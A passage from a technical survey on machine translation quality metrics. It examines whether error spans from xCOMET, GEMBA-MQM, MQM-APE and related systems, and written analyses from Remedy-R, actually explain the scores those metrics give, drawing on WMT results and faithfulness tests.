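
| Metric | Shorter preferred, out of English | Shorter preferred, into English |
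|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without reference | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| COMETKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, listing errors | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The learned metrics tend to rate the shorter version higher, while Gemini tends to rate the longer one higher. Length therefore does little to explain why one translation of a sentence scores higher than another, but it better explains why a paragraph scores lower than a sentence.

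Language models that list errors can also miss more of them in longer texts. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that GPT-4o and two Claude models marked fewer errors when given a whole document than when given the same text in segments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists averaged about 300 tokens per document, against about 1,000 when its lists for the segments were combined. This is consistent with the result for longer passages, because the number of marked errors can rise with length but more slowly than the text grows. Prompting the model to judge one sentence at a time, with the whole document in view, largely solved the problem.

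The language pair also affects the score. *XQ-MEval* (2026) compares nine metrics on nine translation directions at matched levels of quality. At the same quality level, scores differ across directions, and they fall at different rates as quality declines. A score of 0.80 may be ordinary for one language pair and poor for another, and no word in the sentence is responsible for the difference.

### What word values can display

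Whether an attribution can show an effect of length depends on how it removes words. Take an invented metric that ignores meaning and scores a translation of $n$ words as $0.90-0.02n$. "She postponed the session until Thursday" has six words and scores 0.78. If SHAP deletes words, each one lowers the score by 0.02 in any order. If it replaces them with a filler string instead, the length never changes and neither does the score:

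| Treatment of missing words | Baseline score | Value of each word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Replaced with a filler | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations are additive and correct for their own baselines. The first shows the effect of length as a faint, even tint over the whole sentence. The second moves it into the baseline, as integrated gradients also do when they start from the same number of zero embeddings. Even the tint is hard to read, because many displays rescale the colours for each sentence or mark only the top few words, and there are no top words when all the values are equal. An even tint could also come from a reference worded very differently throughout, so the reader couldn't tell from it that length was the cause.

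The influence of the reference is easier to display because the reference has its own words to highlight. Gradients and additive methods can assign values to these words and to the source words, but explaining all the texts together requires a baseline in which two empty texts may count as a perfect match. Assigning one value to each whole text avoids part of this problem. UniTE can score a translation with the source, the reference or both. Subtracting its source-only score from its score with both texts shows how much the reference changed the result for that sentence, without requiring an unrelated or empty reference. If this difference were shown next to the highlights, a user could see whether a low score depends on the choice of reference, but not which reference words lowered it.

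## xCOMET: one model that gives both a score and error spans

The highlights discussed so far come from explanation methods applied to a finished metric. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) built error marking into the metric itself. xCOMET outputs a sentence score and a list of error spans, each rated minor, major or critical. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that users can understand and even debug the score by looking at the spans. The spans do explain part of the score, because xCOMET calculates two ninths of it from them. The other seven ninths come from a separate output, which may or may not depend on the same words.

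### Two outputs on one encoder

Like UniTE, xCOMET encodes the translation jointly with the source, the reference or both. It comes in two sizes, xCOMET-XL with 3.5 billion parameters and xCOMET-XXL with 10.7 billion. Two small networks use the encoder's output. One computes a score, called the regression score, from the embedding at the first position of the joined text. The other uses the embedding of each translated token to label it as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error.

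The two networks therefore use different embeddings. "Thursday" is labelled from the embedding at its own position but, as in UniTE, can affect the regression score only through attention. An encoder could represent the wrong day well enough for it to be labelled and still pass very little of that information to the first position.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\text{loss}=(1-\lambda)\,(\text{error in the score})^2+\lambda\times\text{error in the token labels}$$

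The weight $\lambda$ changes over three stages:

| Stage | Training data | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 million direct assessments, 36 language pairs | 0 |
| 2 | 176,000 translations with MQM annotations, 14 language pairs | 0.983 |
| 3 | about 25,000 translations, each annotated by three experts, plus artificial hallucinations | 0.055 |

The first stage trains the model only to score translations, the second also trains it to label tokens, and the third restores any scoring accuracy lost in the second. The last two stages train both outputs on the experts' error spans, which provide the token labels and are used to calculate the target score. But the loss has no term that rewards agreement between the two outputs.

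### The part of the score that comes from the spans

When a reference is available, xCOMET runs three times: with the source, with the reference and with both. Each run gives a regression score. For the spans, xCOMET averages the label probabilities of the three runs, joins neighbouring error tokens into one span, and gives the span the severity of its worst token. It then applies MQM-style weights to get a span score:

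$$m=\max\left(0,\ \frac{25-(n_{\text{minor}}+5\,n_{\text{major}}+10\,n_{\text{critical}})}{25}\right)$$

The final score is

$$f=\tfrac19\,s_{\text{source}}+\tfrac13\,s_{\text{reference}}+\tfrac13\,s_{\text{both}}+\tfrac29\,m$$

Guerreiro and colleagues chose unequal weights because these gave better results than UniTE's equal ones.

Suppose xCOMET marks "Thursday" as a major error and "session" as a minor one in "She postponed the session until Thursday". The penalty is 6, so the span score is 19/25 = 0.76. With invented regression scores, the calculation looks like this:

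| Part | Value | Weight | Lowers the final score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.73 | 1/9 | 0.030 |
| Reference only | 0.61 | 1/3 | 0.130 |
| Source and reference | 0.64 | 1/3 | 0.120 |
| Spans | 0.76 | 2/9 | 0.053 |

The final score is 0.667, which is 0.333 below a perfect 1. The error spans account for 0.053 of this shortfall, or 16%, with 0.044 due to "Thursday" and 0.009 to "session". The formula doesn't assign the remaining 84% to any word.

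This complicates the correction test. If someone corrects "Thursday" to "Tuesday" and the mark disappears, the final score rises by 0.044 even if none of the three regression scores changes. To test fairly whether the spans explain the rest of the score, one would have to examine the regression scores alone.

### Agreement without explanation

For xCOMET-XXL, the span score correlated at 0.78 with the source-only regression score, 0.77 with the reference-only score and 0.82 with the score that uses both. It correlated at 0.92 with the final score, but the final score includes the span score. If the regression part and the span score vary by the same amount, combining them in the proportions used in the final score would by itself raise a correlation of 0.82 to about 0.89.

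The first three figures are more informative, and they are high. On average, the span score correlated with the experts' scores at 0.525 and the final score at 0.609. If the two outputs had nothing in common beyond what each shares with the experts' scores, their correlation would be only about 0.3. They clearly share more than that, probably including some of the same mistakes. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that the shared encoder aligns the two outputs during training. That is plausible, but the outputs would then have a common cause, and neither would explain the other.

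An invented model shows how far this can go. Its labels correctly mark every major error, while its regression score ignores errors and subtracts 0.02 for each word. In this small sample, longer translations happen to contain more errors:

| Words | Major errors marked | Span score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

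The two scores have a correlation of 1. But correcting all three errors in the last translation without changing the number of words would raise the span score to 1.00 and leave the regression score at 0.60.

The randomisation test would show something similar for the real xCOMET. Randomising the weights in the labelling layer would make the spans meaningless but leave all three regression scores unchanged. If the regression network's weights were randomised instead, those scores would become meaningless and the spans would stay the same.

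### What happens when an error is inserted

xCOMET's regression scores are unlikely to depend on length alone. Guerreiro and colleagues took English translations in which xCOMET had found no errors and damaged them with SMAUG, the tool that Rei and colleagues used on COMET. Any new span must then be a result of the damage. The table gives the share of damaged Chinese–English translations in which xCOMET still marked nothing:

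| Inserted error | xCOMET-XL | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong number | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Wrong name | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Added text | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| Words blanked out and refilled by a model | 5.0% | 17.0% |

They also measured the final score before and after adding errors, which *The Inside Story* had not done for COMET. With xCOMET-XXL, a reversed meaning, a wrong number or a wrong name typically lowered the score by around 20 points out of 100. Marking one critical span directly lowers the score by only 8.9 points, so unless xCOMET marked several spans, the regression scores must have fallen too.

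This is better evidence than a correlation, because the same edit produced both the error span and the drop in score. It supports using the spans as a guide to which words matter to the score, at least for a single serious error in an otherwise good translation. The spans are a much poorer guide to how much each word matters. xCOMET labelled most of these errors as critical, but some barely lowered the score, while others took it from perfect to a level fit for an unrelated sentence. In rare cases the score rose, usually by less than a point.

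The results are grouped by kind of error, so they don't show how the scores changed for translations without a span. If those scores fell as much as the others, the regression output reflected errors not marked by the labels.

### Low scores without spans, and spans without low scores

The formula allows large disagreements between the final score and the error spans. With no spans, the span score is 1 and contributes 0.22, so the final score can be anywhere from 0.22 to 1. With 25 or more penalty points, the span score is 0, but the final score can still be as high as 0.78. Ten minor spans lower the final score by only 0.09, so a translation with that many marked errors can still score 0.91. A correlation of 0.82 is compatible with such cases but doesn't show how common they are.

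A low score without error spans is sometimes correct. When a translation omits content, xCOMET has no word to mark, but the omission can still lower the regression scores.

Human data can also combine a low score with an empty list of error spans. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of rated translations for Indian languages, includes 2,327 English–Hindi translations with both a direct assessment and an MQM score. Of these, 160 have a perfect MQM score and no spans. Another 1,618 score below perfect but have no spans because the original data doesn't include the locations of the errors. A model trained on these as if they were free of errors would learn to give low scores without marking anything. The dataset flags them so that users can leave them out.

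The reverse problem, error spans on correct words, probably occurred in the swap test of Gain and colleagues, where xCOMET-XXL gave correct translations an average score of 0.2356 when they were paired with an unrelated reference. If xCOMET had marked no errors, the span score alone would have contributed 0.222. The source-only run doesn't use the reference, so it should still have rated these translations well, and a score of 0.8 would add another 0.089, for a total of at least 0.311. The actual average was lower, so if Gain and colleagues used the published weights, xCOMET must have marked enough errors in the correct translations to average at least eight penalty points per translation.

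### Marking too much

xCOMET also marks more errors than people do under normal conditions. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), in *xTower*, ran xCOMET-XL without references on 24,781 translations from the 2023 WMT competition. It marked 108,507 spans, compared with 69,564 by human annotators, or about 4.4 per translation against 2.8. Some of the surplus may come from the way xCOMET builds spans. If it labels one token in the middle of a long error as correct, the error becomes two spans and counts twice in the penalty.

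xTower is a language model that receives a translation with marked errors, writes an explanation of each one and suggests a corrected translation. To evaluate the explanations, Treviso and colleagues had six annotators rate how closely each explanation related to the marked span, from 0 (unrelated) to 6 (fully related). They used 50 translations for each combination of language pair (English–German or Chinese–English) and source of spans (xCOMET or humans). The average was about 4.3 for human spans and 3.2 for xCOMET's according to the paper's text, although its table gives 3.3 to 3.5 for the latter.

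These numbers are annotators' ratings of xTower's sentences about the spans, not of the spans themselves or of how well they explain xCOMET's score. An explanation could get a high rating for a wrongly marked span by pointing out that the words contained no error. xTower had also learned from explanations of human-marked spans, so it may be better at writing about spans of that kind. The lower ratings are consistent with Treviso and colleagues' conclusion that xCOMET marks many words that are not errors, but no one changed a marked word to see whether xCOMET's score moved.

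When a detector marks too much, the number of spans can become nearly useless as a measure of quality. *In the Blind* (2026) compares span counts with ratings from error span annotation (ESA), in which people mark errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. The number of human spans correlated with these ratings at −0.69, while the number from an automatic detector correlated at −0.14. On Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the detector marked up to 42 times too much.

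### Leading scores and leading spans

In 2025, WMT tested scores and spans in separate tasks, each against human annotations. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the best scores overall, where references were available, came from TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3. GPT-4.1 was best at ranking whole translation systems, and YiSi-1, an older metric based on embedding similarity, was best at scoring single segments. None of them entered the span task, which had these results, in percent:

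| System | Precision | Recall | F1, all characters pooled | F1, averaged over translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 27.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| xCOMET-XL | 19.4 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| AIP | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| AutoLQA | 15.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| A second human | 47.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 71.6 |

Precision is the share of characters marked by the system that the first human also marked, and recall is the share of characters marked by the first human that the system also marked. F1 combines the two, with half credit when the severity is wrong. The second human covered 14 of the 16 language pairs.

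xCOMET's low recall seems to contradict the finding that it marks too much. But Treviso and colleagues counted spans, while WMT counted characters, so many short spans can still cover less text than a few long ones. The 2025 texts were also longer, and for some languages annotators marked entire segments as wrong because the translation was in the wrong dialect or script. xCOMET had references this time too. Its tendency to mark too much or too little evidently depends on the texts and on how one counts.

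xCOMET took part only as a baseline for spans, so the competition provides no comparison between its spans and its score. AutoLQA, a set of fine-tuned GPT models, entered both tasks, but the organisers judged each output against human data and not against the other.

### Spans from one model, a score from another

Google entered two systems, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. MetricX-25 outputs only a score. It is a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model, turned into an encoder with a regression network on top and trained on direct assessments and MQM scores. GemSpanEval is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that generates a list of error spans and was trained only on MQM annotations. In development tests on three language pairs, its spans had about the same average F1 as xCOMET-XXL's (20.3 against 20.5).

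A user could display GemSpanEval's spans beside MetricX-25's score, but MetricX-25 does not receive those spans as input. The spans and the score would still often seem to match, because MQM scores are sums over the same kind of spans that GemSpanEval was trained to produce, and both models started from Gemma 3. If GemSpanEval marks "Thursday", the user has reason to suspect a mistranslation and to start a correction test on MetricX-25 there. The test is needed to show whether the wrong day lowered the score.

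A list of error spans can also change while the other model's score stays the same. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3 models to find error spans and varied how many types of error the prompt described. When the prompt described more types, the models found more real errors but also marked more correct words. If someone used these spans to explain a MetricX-25 score, the explanation would depend on the wording of a prompt that MetricX-25 never received.

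The third task of the 2025 competition came close to a correction test across models. Teams had to improve translations using quality information that included error spans, and the organisers measured the change in COMETKiwi's score. One entry blanked out the words marked as errors and had a language model fill the gaps. COMETKiwi's score fell in all six language pairs, by 0.011 on average. A baseline that gave Gemma 3 the quality estimates from xCOMET-XL left the score unchanged on average. These results don't show that the marked words have no effect on COMETKiwi's score, because the new words may have been wrong too, the marked ones may have been right, and most of the translations already had high scores. A proper test would use corrections that a translator had checked.

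### The 2026 competition

In the newest edition, the organisers convert submitted spans into a score unless a team opts out (WMT, 2026). Each major error takes 10 points off 100 and each minor error 2.5, down to a minimum of 0. With "Thursday" as a major error and "session" as a minor one, the converted score is 87.5. The two spans fully explain that score but not the 0.667 that xCOMET gave the same sentence in the earlier example, so it matters which score a user sees.

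Teams could also submit a separate system for scores, and some used no spans. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompt GPT-5.4 to rate each translation without identifying errors or justifying the rating. Any highlights shown next to a Pterodactyl score would have to come from another method. The system also processes up to 20 segments in one batch to save money, so a segment's score might depend partly on its neighbours, and highlights within the segment could not show that influence.

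*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) takes the opposite approach, deriving the spans, the score and a verdict on whether the segment is error-free from one merged list of errors. FACET builds this list by prompting GPT-4.1 mini three times, for fluency, accuracy and consistency. The displayed spans can still be incomplete. Consistency errors, such as two different names for the same person, may involve several places in a document. When FACET can't assign such an error a single position, it omits the error from the span output but counts it in the score. FACET also rates severity from 1 to 4 but displays only "minor" or "major", so two spans with the same label can lower the score by different amounts.

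## Metrics that compute the score from a list of errors

xCOMET computes two ninths of its score from error spans. Some metrics built on large language models compute the whole score that way. The model lists the errors in a translation with their severities, and a fixed formula adds up the penalties. The list then accounts for the score exactly, but why the model listed those errors is still an open question.

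### From the list to the score

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) gives GPT-4 a source sentence and its translation, without a reference, and asks for the critical, major and minor errors. The prompt contains the same three worked examples for every language pair. In the 2023 WMT metrics competition, GEMBA-MQM ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as human experts 96.5% of the time, the highest of any metric.

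The score is a weighted sum:

$$S=-(25\,n_{\text{critical}}+5\,n_{\text{major}}+n_{\text{minor}})$$

If the model lists "Thursday" as a major error and "session" as a minor one, "She postponed the session until Thursday" scores −6, with −5 from "Thursday" and −1 from "session", as in the human MQM score. Deletion and Shapley values give the same division because the score is just the sum of these penalties.

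A list can also include errors that can't be shown by highlighting words in the translation. One worked example in the prompt is a German translation with two major and two minor errors, which would score −12. One major error is the omission of "the account holder". These words appear in the list in English, as in the source, because the German has nothing to mark. A display that coloured only the German words would leave 5 of the 12 points unexplained.

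AutoMQM, from *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), works the same way with Google's PaLM-2 models. According to the paper, a key advantage is that users can inspect the errors responsible for a score. *INSTRUCTSCORE* (2023) uses a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on synthetic data from GPT-4. It compares the translation with a reference and gives each error a location, a type, a severity and a written explanation. The severities determine the score, so the written explanations could be wrong without affecting it.

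The exact division fails when the penalties add up to more than the score's floor allows. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, stop the sum at −25, so a single critical error gives the minimum score and further errors don't change it. Another worked example in the GEMBA-MQM prompt has two critical errors and a minor one. Their penalties add up to 51, but with this floor the score is −25, and it would still be −25 if just one of the critical errors were corrected. An extra rule is again needed to divide the 25 points among the errors. Shapley values would assign 12.33 points to each critical error and 0.33 to the minor one.

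### From the translation to the list

The formula explains why a list with "Thursday" on it gives −6, but not why the model put "Thursday" there. The correction test can be adapted to this question. If $y$ is the translation of source $x$, and $y_i$ is the version with error $i$ corrected, the list predicts that

$$S(x,y_i)-S(x,y)=w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the penalty for that error. To check this, one has to run the model again on the corrected translation. These are some possible results after "Thursday" becomes "Tuesday":

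| New list | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "session" (minor) | −1 | 5 |
| "session" (minor), "Tuesday" (major) | −6 | 0 |
| "session" (minor), "until" (minor) | −2 | 4 |
| no errors | 0 | 6 |

The formula holds in every row, but only the first row matches the prediction. In the second row, the model marks the right day as readily as the wrong one, so the mismatch with "Dienstag" cannot be why it marked the wrong day. In the last row, the wrong day apparently also contributed to the mark on "session". Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the model needs to be run several times on the original translation as a control.

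An earlier version of Kocmi and Federmann's prompt included "locale convention" as a type of error, for example a wrong currency or date format. GPT used it to mark "Euros" in "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation from Czech. They suspect it did so because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. The mark fully accounts for the lost points, but if they are right, the source language caused it rather than a fault in the translation. Presenting the same sentence as a translation from Slovak would test this, because Slovakia uses the euro.

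Locale errors made up 32% of the errors that GPT-3.5 listed on a large test set covering 15 languages. When Kocmi and Federmann removed this category from the prompt, the total number of errors fell from about 2.49 million to 2.11 million, although the translations were the same. About half of the locale errors disappeared and the rest moved to other categories. Terminology errors rose from 17,000 to 290,000. The wording of the prompt therefore affects both how many points a translation loses and the stated reason for losing them.

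*Rubric-as-Experts*, in which Xu and colleagues varied how many types of error a prompt described, reports a more direct test of whether only the types that a model names influence it. When they removed all the other types from the prompt for Qwen3-8B on Chinese–English translations, the share of human-marked error words that the model found fell from about 0.70 to 0.46. Many correctly marked spans disappeared even when the model still named the same type of error. The descriptions of unused types had therefore affected which errors the model listed. Xu and colleagues suggest that these descriptions lead the model to examine the translation from more angles.

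### MQM-APE: keeping the errors worth correcting

The errors that language models list often differ from those that people mark. Liu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *SiniticMTError*, found that several models had limited precision on translations into Chinese languages. Lu and colleagues try to improve the lists by removing errors whose correction does not help. They use one language model in three roles:

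1. As evaluator, the model lists errors using the GEMBA-MQM prompt.
2. As post-editor, it produces a separate corrected translation for each listed error, given the marked words and the type of error.
3. As verifier, it compares each corrected translation with the original and picks the better one. It does this twice, to reduce the effect of the order in which it sees them.

If a correction doesn't win, MQM-APE removes the error from the list, then calculates the score from the remaining errors.

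Lu and colleagues tested eight open models on 106,758 translations from the 2022 WMT competition. The table shows five of the models, with percentages before and after filtering. System accuracy is how often the metric orders systems as experts do, and segment accuracy is the same measure for individual translations. Span precision is the share of words marked by the metric that experts also marked.

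| Model | System accuracy | Segment accuracy | Span precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.4 → 83.2 | 49.5 → 51.0 | 9.0 → 10.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.5 → 85.0 | 51.8 → 53.3 | 16.2 → 17.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.2 → 88.3 | 53.1 → 54.2 | 9.9 → 10.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 84.7 → 85.8 | 53.8 → 54.5 | 9.2 → 10.3 |
| Tower 13B | 83.6 → 85.0 | 52.1 → 52.3 | 21.2 → 21.4 |

MQM-APE raised segment accuracy for all eight models, by between 0.5 and 14.4 points, on 1,000 translations into four Indian languages. Removing errors at random made the results worse for every model, so the gains do not come just from shorter error lists. Most of the errors MQM-APE removed were minor.

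Span precision improved by at most 1.4 points. Even after filtering, experts had not marked 79% to 90% of the words that the models marked. A metric can evidently rank systems well even when its error lists contain mostly the wrong words, perhaps because the number and severity of the listed errors roughly follow translation quality. Although such lists are implausible, they account for the score exactly because the metric computes the score from them.

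MQM-APE resembles a correction test, but it tests the translation rather than the metric. Its verifier checks whether $y_i$ is a better translation than $y$. MQM-APE doesn't run the evaluator on $y_i$, so it doesn't show whether the evaluator would drop the error from its list or what the new score would be. Lu and colleagues also got comparable results with COMETKiwi as the verifier. In that version, a different metric determines which errors stay, so the results don't explain why the language model listed them.

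The filter can also be wrong about individual errors. It drops a real error if the post-editor fails to correct it, and it may keep a false one if the post-editor improves something else. Lu and colleagues suspect that Tower 13B sometimes corrected several major errors at once, which would make those errors hard to tell apart.

An error that MQM-APE discards still lowered the translation's original GEMBA-MQM score. Explaining that score therefore requires the unfiltered list, including the false errors, because the filtered list explains only the new score.

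MQM-APE already produces a corrected translation for every listed error, so a real correction test would need little more work. The remaining steps would be to score each corrected translation with the evaluator and compare the gain in score with the penalty for that error.

### Sentence scores from predicted spans

Xu and colleagues designed *Rubric-as-Experts* to find error spans, but they also calculate a sentence score from the severities that the model assigns, with penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. They set no maximum penalty, so the division among errors is always exact. The table compares the correlations with human MQM scores, using earlier results for the other metrics:

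| Metric | English–German, Spearman | English–German, Pearson | Chinese–English, Spearman | Chinese–English, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-as-Experts | 0.473 | 0.458 | 0.383 | 0.412 |
| DCSQE | 0.432 | 0.416 | 0.464 | 0.376 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.404 | 0.355 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.401 | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.326 |
| InstructScore | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.364 | 0.280 |

DCSQE is a trained QE model that, like xCOMET, combines a score computed from its spans with a separately predicted one. Rubric-as-Experts has the highest figure in three of the four columns, although it was never trained on sentence scores. A score that a list of errors fully explains can therefore compete with scores from opaque networks. But a Pearson correlation of 0.458 means the penalties account for only about 21% of the variation in the human scores.

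The list also depends on decisions made before the language model looks for errors. Small trained classifiers choose which categories of error the prompt describes and in how much detail. Another classifier first decides whether the translation needs checking. It passed 386 of the 1,664 Chinese–English test translations as correct, including 36 in which people had marked errors. All 386 received a perfect score without being checked by the language model, so an empty list doesn't show whether the model looked for errors.

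### A written analysis followed by a number

Remedy-R writes an analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then gives a score from 0 to 100. It has no formula for computing the score from the analysis. In one example, the analysis describes two German phrases as distorting the meaning and some wording as awkward, and the score is 65. Remedy-R doesn't assign a penalty to each criticism, so a reader can't work out why the score is 65 and not 50, or which criticism lowered it the most.

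The training doesn't connect the analysis with the score either. Remedy-R learns from pairs of translations with human scores, and its reward is

$$r=r_{\text{rank}}\,(1-\beta\psi)$$

Here $r_{\text{rank}}$ is 1 if the two predicted scores are in the right order and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ grows with their distance from the human scores, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. An output that identifies the real error gets the same reward as one that invents an error if their scores are the same. The developers tried adding a penalty for poor explanations but left it out of the main version because it had little effect.

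The analysis may still influence the score, since the model generates the score with the analysis in its context. But the source and the translation are also in its context, so the model could produce the score without using the analysis.

*Remedy-R* offers two kinds of evidence that the explanations are faithful. The first is the GPT-4 check described earlier, which does not use the metric's score. Its average ratings ranged from 76.9 to 79.5 out of 100, depending on the size of the model.

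In the other check, a translation model revised its own work with or without Remedy-R's analysis. The table shows the average xCOMET-XXL scores over 11 language pairs:

| Size of both models | Original | Revised without analysis | Revised with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 14B | 68.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| 32B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

The analysis helped at every size, so it contains useful information about the translation. But as with MQM-APE, a better translation doesn't show what produced the metric's score, because an editor could benefit just as much from an analysis by someone who had never seen the score.

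A suitable test would change the analysis and generate the score again. Suppose the analysis includes a sentence criticizing "Thursday" as the wrong day, and the score is 65. The tester deletes that sentence, leaves the source and translation unchanged, and has the model generate a new score. If the score rises to 85, it depended on the criticism, but if it stays at 65, it was probably based directly on the translation. Two controls would be to reword the sentence without changing its meaning and to add an invented error. The result is unknown for Remedy-R but known in advance for GEMBA-MQM, where deleting a major error always adds 5 points if the score is above the floor.

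Remedy-R's scores agree better with human scores when its developers run it several times and average the results. Each run produces its own analysis, so showing just one would explain only one of the scores in the average.

### Finding errors without written reasoning

The closest experiment so far removes the reasoning altogether. In *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to find error spans, first on answers alone, then with rewards for correct answers that followed written reasoning. The finished model can work with or without reasoning. On Chinese–English, its F1 score for error spans was 0.292 with reasoning and 0.293 without. On English–German, it was 0.264 with reasoning and 0.250 without.

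The model therefore finds errors about as well without writing out its reasoning. When it does write out its reasoning, this may still change which errors it lists, since different lists can produce similar averages.

Dang and colleagues also examined the model's internal states as it read a translation, before it wrote anything. They trained small networks to predict from these states which words the model would later list as errors. The predictions were better after the training on answers alone than before it. The model may therefore partly choose the errors before it starts reasoning, in which case the reasoning would partly justify a decision already made. The evidence is indirect, because a network can detect information that the model never uses, and this model's training had deliberately strengthened its ability to answer without reasoning.

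### Convincing evidence that the decision does not need

Research on other tasks has measured how far the plausibility of language models' explanations can differ from their faithfulness. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, had two models classify texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each text, the model gave a label, copied the words that served as evidence, and wrote an explanation either in the language of the text or in English. They tested faithfulness by masking the evidence and checking whether the label changed, and plausibility by measuring how well the evidence overlapped with words that people had chosen.

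These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi texts, with explanations in Hindi and then in English:

| Task | Correct labels | Label changes when evidence is masked | Overlap with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.811 → 0.806 | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Fact-checking | 0.741 → 0.735 | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| Hate speech | 0.691 → 0.687 | 0.616 → 0.567 | 0.354 → 0.290 |

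In fact-checking, the English explanations came with evidence that people would find slightly more convincing, but masking it changed the label only about a sixth as often. Masking the evidence had less effect when the explanation was in English in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. In 16 of them, the evidence also overlapped more with human evidence. The share of correct labels never changed by more than 0.01.

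This is a deletion test and has the weaknesses of all such tests. If the models copied fewer words as evidence when writing in English, masking those words would change fewer labels. But Banerjee and colleagues also masked everything except the evidence, and in all 24 combinations the label stayed the same more often with the English explanations. Shorter evidence alone would make that result less likely.

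None of these tasks involves scoring translations, but Remedy-R's format allows the same kind of gap because the analysis can change while the score stays the same. This is much less likely when a formula computes the score from the listed errors. If asking for English comments led GEMBA-MQM to list different errors, the score would change too, unless the penalties added up to the same total.

### How far people's marks explain their scores

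In error span annotation, people mark errors and then choose the score themselves. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, introduced the method and looked for the formula that best predicted the ratings of English–German translations from the marks:

$$\text{score}=-1\times n_{\text{minor}}-4.8\times n_{\text{major}}$$

This is very close to the MQM weights of 1 and 5. But well-chosen weights don't guarantee that the formula predicts the ratings well. The number of major errors correlated with the ratings at −0.52 and the number of minor errors at −0.20. If the two counts are unrelated, their best weighted sum would reach a correlation of about 0.56 and account for only 31% of the variation in the ratings, even though the same person had marked the errors moments before giving the rating.

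Some of the rest is noise: when the annotators rated the same translations again two months later, their new ratings correlated with the old ones at only 0.40. The formula also treats all major errors alike and can count one mistake twice. For example, one annotator marked the two parts of a single wrong German verb as separate errors, but still gave the sentence 70 out of 100.

The ratings also seem to reflect problems that the annotators didn't mark. To check that annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators gave the damaged version a lower rating in 86% of cases but marked the damage in only 56%. So in at least 30% of cases they gave a lower rating without marking the damage, though some of these differences could be due to chance. A separate group using MQM, where the marks determine the score, gave the damaged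 version a lower score in 78% of cases and marked the damage in 76%.

This additional information makes the ratings more useful. Kocmi and colleagues compared the direct ratings, and scores calculated from the same annotators' error marks, with an independent set of expert MQM scores. The direct ratings had the higher Kendall rank correlation in both groups of annotators, at 0.227 versus 0.170 in one and 0.250 versus 0.236 in the other. A metric that calculates its score only from listed errors can't account for a problem it hasn't listed, so the design that makes its explanation exact may also make its score less accurate.
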